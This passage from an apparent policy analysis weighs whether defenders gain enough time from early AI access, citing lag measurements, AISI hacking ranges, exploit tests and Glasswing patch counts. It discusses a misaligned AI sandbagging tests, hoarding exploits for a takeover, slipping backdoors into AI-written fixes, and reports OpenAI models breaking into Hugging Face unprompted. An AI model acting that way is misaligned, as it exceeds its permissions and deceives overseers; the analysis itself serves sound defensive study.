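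The peaceful ending of Veld's scenario is weak evidence that a real misaligned follower would settle. He let the treaty hold largely because that was easier to model than its collapse. He also tried one ending without a joint successor AI and another in which that AI served many nations, but both ran into problems. He finished with something close to the second ending of *AI 2027*, and didn't know whether this reflected a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination.

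The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates since publishing *AI 2027*, but not the scenario's race ending. In November 2025, the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that its members' median estimates were somewhat later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defences have a better chance if AI takes longer to arrive, so the earlier dates are mildly bad news for defenders.

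*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next large scenario, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly. This would give everyone more time, not just the people whom a leader with a head start chose to help. Ten years would be enough to finish a 60-month building programme if someone paid for it.

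None of these scenarios can show how likely a takeover is. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance of happening. Other stories may end the same way, so the ending could still be likely. One surprising event doesn't discredit a scenario either. As Zvi points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027.

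## Tests of how far followers lag and what each new model can break

The second company's lag in those scenarios is an assumption. Researchers can measure real lags by giving older and newer models the same tasks. If an open-weight model released in June does as well as the best closed model (one whose developer keeps its parameters private) from February, it is four months behind. The leader's lead is probably no longer than this, and may be shorter, because a rival company's closed model could be much closer.

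### Months behind

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, based its figure of 4 to 7 months on two kinds of hacking test that it gave to two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first kind was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in software, including 18 that needed only a general technical background and eight meant for people with at least ten years in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

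The second kind of test was a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

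AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

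The followers were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts don't help if the model stalls at the same step every time, but if it occasionally gets through, its low price makes up for much of its unreliability.

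CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, a later model from the same developer, lags by 6 to 7 months in hacking. The lags in general ability are shorter.

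| Who measured it | Ability | When | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network (GLM-5.2) | July 2026 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 |
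| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 |

Part of the difference comes from what each test covers. A general index averages many abilities, so a model can be three months behind on average and seven months behind at hacking. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged further on the long attack than on the short tasks. This is some reason to expect a longer lag in anything that takes sustained planning, as a takeover would.

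The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows between releases and shrinks when a new open-weight model catches up. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one released four months earlier, and the next open-weight model comes out three months later. Just before that second release, the best open-weight model is seven months behind. Epoch's general figure of four months is an average over several months, while AISI compares the release dates of particular models.

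The table shows no clear trend, because the measurements are few and were made in different ways. The hacking lag may have shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but the longer October figure came from a different organisation using a different test. AISI also warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

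All of these lags are measured from one public release to another. A leader that uses a model internally for two months before releasing it is therefore two months further ahead than the release dates suggest. A late entrant might never release its model, which would leave outsiders with no date to count from. Developers can also add a little time by deliberately delaying a release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but it adds little to a lag of six months.

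### What a month is worth

Two followers that are both four months behind the leader can trail it in capability by very different amounts. The four-month lag Epoch AI found equaled 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI compares this gap with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The index is also imprecise. Its range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model in the spring, was 148 to 159, which includes the estimate of 158 for GPT-5.5.

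Followers can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after only the first stage of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

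Suppose a follower is always exactly six months behind on this measure. On the old trend, the gap between its loss and the leader's is 0.011. When the leader speeds up, the follower continues at the old rate for another six months. By then the gap has grown sevenfold, to 0.078, even though the follower is still six months behind.

The gap in useful ability has probably not grown nearly as much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

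OpenAI's figures show the same problem over a longer period. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from the second stage. A comparison of losses would have shown almost no gap between the leader and a follower six months behind in those years. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

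Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that METR has since revised its result to a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, and that two broad capability indexes show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

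gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, the fast decline comes from a company catching up with its own plans, and it will end. In the example above, the gap would shrink back to 0.011 within six months of the leader's return to the old rate. A burst of progress would then give the leader a large advantage, but only for about as many months as the followers lag behind it.

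Capability indexes do show an earlier speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. At twice the speed, a follower four months behind trails by twice as many points. However, Epoch AI found no acceleration on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

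According to the same post, Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI and passed it. So a gap that opens because the leader adopts a method first may close when the follower adopts it too, and the follower can end up ahead.

Faster progress helps defenders by giving a leader that is six months ahead a larger advantage in finding flaws. But the late entrant also improves more in each six months, so defenders have more to repair in the same time.

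### A hardened network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs at first, and that a later version succeeded in 6. The later version was also the first model to complete a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. Neither result is much evidence of how these models would do against a well-run company, because The Last Ones is weakly defended and its designers put in a route for the attacker to find.

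AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the British government's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its protections include encrypted internal traffic, automatic security software on the computers, and a separate machine for administrators (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

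AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that fails about one time in five could still succeed twelve times in a row, but a model that fails half the time would be very unlikely to.

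A typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The network was easier to attack than a real one in several ways. It had no security staff and no AI system responding to intrusions. The designers had turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A set-up error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. Some of these differences would help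 a real defender, but others, such as the old equipment in real networks, would help a real attacker.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. In a typical run, security staff would have had 15 hours to notice and disconnect GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with more than 42 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, suggests that AI intruders may not have become much harder to notice. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on tasks that involved avoiding detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, so AISI's result does not prove that every network is vulnerable.

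Irregular's scores on other individual tasks also differed only modestly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94 percent and 85 percent of the time. But in an attack that takes 30 steps, a model with a 94 percent chance of completing each step finishes 16 percent of the time, and one with a 99.5 percent chance finishes 86 percent of the time. Defenders who saw only that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on Zero Energy would have had little warning of what the next model could do.

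AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, so its results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing without safeguards is still the right choice for a study of late entrants, because a careless developer might never install them and others could run an open-weight model without them.

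### From a published fix to a working attack

A company that keeps its software up to date can go years without a breach, even if a determined expert could enter its network. But when a vendor publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Writing such an attack used to take experts weeks. In a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more for 16 of them.

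Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far Anthropic's models could shorten this. They gave the models 18 published fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs on web pages, and 21 for the kernel, or core, of Windows. A model first had to crash the software by triggering the flaw that the fix repaired, then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain access it shouldn't have. Automatic graders checked that each Firefox exploit worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one.

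| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 was not far behind Mythos Preview at causing crashes, but it wrote far fewer exploits and none for Windows. As with Zero Energy, a fairly small difference in the early steps came with a very large difference in the final result. Mythos Preview was also more dependable. Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each Firefox flaw, and Mythos Preview caused the crash every time for seven flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8.

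Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The typical Firefox fix was public for 19 days before users received it in an update. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service takes about seven days to offer a new fix to 90 percent of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before the first of those computers received the fix.

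These tests cover only one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against a single component outside the full browser, and in the Windows tests the attacker already had an ordinary account on the computer. A real attacker would also have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. Anthropic was testing its own models, with safeguards off. It could be accused of advertising them, although its graders made the results hard to exaggerate.

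Some of this ability soon reached open-weight models, which anyone can download. In late October 2026, less than five months after Anthropic published its results, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. In Anthropic's June tests, no model except Mythos Preview had managed more than two Firefox exploits. The two experiments used different flaws and rules, so comparing them can't give an exact lag.

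A leader's aligned systems may find flaws that a late entrant six months behind could not. Publishing the fixes reveals those flaws to the late entrant early, and the tests suggest that a model needs less skill to exploit a flaw once somebody has fixed it. Publishing can therefore make users less safe until they install the fixes.

This exposure depends on how quickly fixes reach users. If vendors publish 100 fixes a month and each takes 19 days to arrive, about 63 are public but missing from users' computers at any time. If each takes 7 days, there are about 23. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has already moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. But even a week is much longer than 12 hours. To change the order of events, vendors would have to deliver each fix within hours of publishing it, or keep it private until the update was ready.

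Fixes that users have installed before the late entrant arrives still protect them, however fast it can write exploits. The systems in danger are those still waiting for fixes and those that never get them. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems and medical devices, whose owners can often install updates only at fixed times or must wait for the manufacturer.

### Defences built against last year's attacker

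Zero Energy was a good defence against earlier models. A company that copied its design and tested it only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail and had no reason to change anything. The next generation of models broke in every time. A late entrant at the level of GPT-6 Astra would find many networks in the same position, because their owners had prepared for weaker attackers.

By a rough calculation, those owners may have little time. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, one should reach the same level between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A company that started rebuilding its network at the November launch, and spent as long on it as AISI spent on Zero Energy, would finish in mid-April. GPT-6.2 Astra could already break into the rebuilt network for $168, unless the company added defenses that Zero Energy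 lacked, such as people or AI systems watching for intruders.

Judgements about which flaws are urgent go out of date too. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. As Xiao and colleagues point out, Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do. An administrator who follows them and leaves the unlikely flaws until later is not accounting for attackers who use AI.

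Defences that depend less on the attacker's skill should last longer. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important software in programming languages that rule out common kinds of error, and using hardware that blocks whole families of attack. These measures remove flaws nobody has found yet, including some that only a future model could find. They can't block every attack, and replacing old code takes much longer than patching it, but developers can start without waiting for the leader's AI.

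The tests provide little evidence about detection, the other obvious way to compensate for a weak barrier. AISI's networks have no active defenders, so nobody knows how many of the 23 successful runs would have succeeded against a competent security team, or against a team with its own copy of GPT-6.2 Astra. The second case is closer to the disputed situation, in which the leader's systems defend the network and the attacker is months behind them. The AISI test had a new model attack an unattended network, so it doesn't show that an older model could defeat a new one.

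The tests also measure what models can do when asked. OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for hacking the same way. A model meets it if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. But in each experiment a person supplied the goal, and the model had no reason to hide, wait or save its best method for later.

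A misaligned system might do all three. It might also deliberately perform badly in tests, which would make both its measured ability and its measured lag wrong. OpenAI's models once broke into Hugging Face's systems without instructions, which is closer to this than anything in the tests, though OpenAI says Astra had no part in it. Administrative control of a small research network is also far short of control of a country. Still, work that once took a skilled team weeks now costs less than a plane ticket, and a system planning a takeover would need to get into a great many networks.

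## What happened when defenders got strong models first

The networks in AISI's tests had nobody to repair them. But in 2026, the owners of much real-world software could work on it with a model that criminals could not yet download. This was the closest thing so far to a real test of the optimists' claim.

On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports widely used free software. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on June 2.

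The defenders' head start lasted about five months. By early September, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Later that month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on Anthropic's website, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated attempts, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

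### From a flaw to an installed fix

Glasswing's partners search their own code for flaws and repair them privately. Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes counts of what happens to the flaws it finds there.

Claude first identifies a possible flaw. An outside security firm tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it already, a report goes to the people who maintain the program's code. They have to understand the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release a new version. Then everyone who uses the program has to install it.

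Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, says that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The slow part of the work used to be finding flaws, and is now checking, reporting and repairing them. In open-source software, Claude had marked 6,202 possible flaws as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these, and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

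The counts are larger when they include minor flaws. The May and November figures both come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its disclosure programme. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and pointed out that "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers, not made public.

| Open-source flaws of any severity | May 22 | November 2 |
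|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. Some reports are mistaken and need no patch, so the real backlog is smaller. But a flaw counts as patched once maintainers release the fix, even if nobody has installed it.

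In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also already overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The first reason is much weaker now that several more months have passed. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

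People also have to check the candidate vulnerabilities before maintainers see them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 had been checked by October. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unchecked findings straight to projects that ask for them. This removes the wait for checking, but it leaves the checking to maintainers, who already have a queue of their own.

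### A dispute about the count

The security company VulnCheck follows Glasswing closely and thinks its results are poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. By November 2, Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. The rest of the ledger consisted of 193 findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, 419 it had withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates.

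VulnCheck especially criticized the recent trend, in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws to its total between early September and early November but marked only 15 more flaws as fixed.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German article written with AI assistance, compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found them accurate but incomplete. The dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, 629 in total, but the ledger lists only 217 of these as "fixed". Repairs also continued, though slowly, through the period when the ledger suggests they nearly stopped. The VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, so its count rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15.

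By either count, most of the reported flaws were still unpatched. The 629 patches cover 12 percent of them, and the 217 cover about 4 percent. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be harsh, and Anthropic has a reason to be generous. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

They also disagree about how good the findings are. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure counts flaws somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The reviews covered only about a sixth of the candidates. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated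 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic, of which 34 were public by early November. He had judged that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he had yet to assess the other nine. So many reports were arriving from all sources that, since late October, curl has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them too.

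Nobody outside the partner organisations can check most of the 10,000 serious flaws from May. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have installed the fixes would put them at risk. That is a good reason for delay, but it means outsiders have to take the participating companies' word for the best part of Glasswing's record.

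From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it becomes public, and 45 days to fix other flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and that this is no longer true. Garrity had already found 18 flaws that somebody patched before Anthropic reported them.

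Rediscovery helps defenders who repair flaws quickly, because the flaws they fix are the ones an attacker's model would have found. It also means that keeping a flaw secret no longer does much to protect maintainers with a long backlog of repairs.

### Firefox

Mozilla did much better with its Firefox browser, shipping 423 security fixes in April 2026, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the model with finding 271 of the flaws, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. One flaw fixed in the campaign was 20 years old.

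Before Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had built a system for finding and handling flaws. It ran many copies of a model at once, each looking for flaws in one file. Each copy had to write a test that triggered the flaw it reported, which filtered out most of the mistaken reports that maintainers like Stenberg have to reject by hand. The system also removed duplicates and passed each flaw to engineers who knew that part of the code. When a better model became available, Mozilla only had to swap it in.

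More than 100 people contributed code to the 423 fixes. A lone maintainer working at their average rate would have needed over eight years. Mozilla could also tell its staff to put other work aside, and it controls the updates that users receive. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers and have none of these advantages.

Other organisations that repair their own code have also moved quickly. In three weeks, companies used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports an even larger clean-up inside Anthropic, but not how serious the issues were. So the open-source backlog probably depends more on who must make the repairs than on how hard they are.

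Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win "decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the defender has a fix. Until recently, a skilled attacker could spend months finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. If machines can find everything a human expert can, defenders can find those flaws too, without months of expert work. Programs contain a finite number of flaws, so Mozilla expects defenders to eventually be able to find them all.

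In support, Mozilla says Mythos Preview found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds of flaw, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they could understand. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about only one model in the spring of 2026. A stronger late entrant might still find flaws like the 20 deeper ones in the earlier 100-flaw example. Mozilla also says it has not yet found all the old flaws, and it warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear faster than anyone finds them.

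Firefox's design is better evidence that a defence can survive a stronger attacker. The browser runs each website in a sandbox, and researchers had escaped from it several times by tampering with shared objects that the more privileged part of the program relied on. Mozilla locked those objects instead of fixing each case separately. It later found in its logs that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

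### How many flaws attackers used

Large software companies are also fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). These fixes still have to reach users, and attackers can use a published fix to help build an exploit.

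Attackers have not exploited a larger share of security flaws as the number recorded has grown. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4 percent. The share was lower for flaws credited to Anthropic, at 2 out of 442.

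If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the percentage exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4 percent, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 recorded flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. They may also exploit some of this year's flaws later.

VulnCheck interprets the low figure for the flaws Anthropic found as a sign that they are not very useful to attackers. The figure could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws first, which was Glasswing's purpose. Mozilla says a single serious flaw is seldom enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker usually has to combine several.

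The release of GLM-5.3 did not immediately cause a disaster either. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6, more than a month later. This is only mildly reassuring, since victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and some may not yet know they were attacked.

### Equipment that waits for its updates

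The computers that run pumps, power lines and factory machinery often can't update themselves the way browsers do. A post on the programming blog jyn.dev argues that installing fixes is now harder than making them. Some critical systems need a visit from a technician, and others need a slow, carefully planned update to keep the service running. A fix for Linux also doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012. The post gives no figures for how long such equipment goes without updates. Anthropic's new disclosure policy makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the vendor in those cases.

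Suppose a water company has 600 controllers that technicians must update in person, and they can update three each working day. One round of updates takes 200 working days, or about nine months. If the company had received a perfect fix on the day Glasswing began, it would have finished about four months after GLM-5.3 became available. It would then have to start another round to fix any flaws people had found in the meantime.

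Owners can protect such equipment without fixing every flaw in it. They can disconnect it from the internet, put a well-maintained computer between it and the outside world, or require a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in. The jyn.dev post argues for more disconnection and for requiring physical access to update critical systems. A misaligned AI would then need a person or a robot on site. But every fix would also need a visit, so the patch gap would grow.

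Operators need people and money for any of this. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026) that Anthropic has recruited 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial equipment. This should help operators find weaknesses, but it doesn't give small utilities more technicians to fix them. The jyn.dev post recommends government grants, regular test attacks and repair deadlines. It raises the concern that, without these measures, the most likely outcome is a pile of warnings that nobody acts on.

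### Replacing and proving code

Defenders can also replace weak programs instead of patching them one flaw at a time. Much of the world's older software is written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let an attacker read or change parts of the computer's memory. Many of the flaws published on Anthropic's dashboard come from such mistakes. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them.

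Rewriting a large program used to cost too much, but AI may change this, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a draft dated July 26. Programmers used an Anthropic model to convert Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in less than two weeks. There are fewer examples of conversion from C or C++, and the American defence research agency DARPA is funding work on automating it. Mozilla is more cautious about its own browser, saying that it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ and that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw.

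Rescorla also doubts that AI rewrites will necessarily be safer. A rewrite produces more new code than people can properly review, so they have to trust the model that wrote it. The new program may have no memory errors but still let the wrong people log in.

Formal verification, which Rescorla and the jyn.dev post both recommend, would reduce the need for trust. Programmers write down exactly what a program must do, and then a person or an AI produces a mathematical proof that the code does it. A separate, much simpler program checks every step of the proof. If the proof is correct, it doesn't matter whether a careless person or a hostile AI wrote it. Even a much stronger AI that arrived later could not exploit a flaw that the proof rules out.

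A proof covers only the written requirements. Proving that a valve opens only on an authorised command won't help if someone persuades an authorised engineer to send the command. Programmers can also leave out a requirement because they haven't thought of the attack. And the company with 600 controllers would still have to install the verified program on each of them, though it might need to update them less often afterwards.

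### Who the head start helped

Rescorla thinks "the current situation favors attackers" and may continue to for some time. Attackers have similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws and use them before defenders can install the fixes. He accepts that Mozilla may eventually be right about finding every flaw, but does not think other defenders can infer much from its success, because Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview.

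This is a strong objection to Mozilla's advice for the software industry, since most defenders get a model when everyone else does. It is much weaker against the optimists, who claim that early access helps, because an aligned leader could give that access to whichever defenders it chose. Firefox is a good example of what a prepared organisation can do with a few months' lead.

Open-source maintainers had the same few months, and thousands of reported flaws were still unfixed at the end. Optimists can fairly say that Glasswing was a first attempt and that future models will write and test more of the fixes. Anthropic already includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can. Better models could greatly shorten the queues for checking and repair. They would help less with the technician's 600 visits, and an attacker looking for the easiest target would probably choose the water company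 over the browser.

Anthropic set up Glasswing because it feared that criminals and hostile states would misuse strong models, and the exploitation figures describe what such human attackers did. A ransom gang needs only one way into one company that will pay, so it has little use for most of 100,000 flaws. A misaligned system planning a takeover might collect thousands of them and use none until it was ready, so the exploited share could stay at 1.4 percent until the day of the attack.

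Nobody has shown that the defenders' models were aligned. Rescorla says it is generally impractical to establish that a model is not malicious, because it could behave well in tests and badly in real use. This mattered less in 2026 than it might have, because security firms reproduced many of the findings and Mozilla's engineers reviewed the patches. But those checks are also a large part of why repairs were slow. A maintainer with hundreds of open reports will be tempted to accept AI-written fixes without reading them. That would speed up repairs, but it would also give a misaligned model a way into the computer of everyone who uses the software.

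## Trials and estimates of defences against engineered disease

Defences against disease have to go into buildings, factories and people's bodies, which takes longer than sending a software repair to millions of computers in a day. They are therefore the hardest test of the claim that early aligned systems could prepare the world in time. The COVID-19 pandemic showed that designing a vaccine can take far less time than the steps that follow. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. The first volunteer received an injection 63 days after the design was ready, and American regulators authorised the vaccine after 340 days, on December 18.

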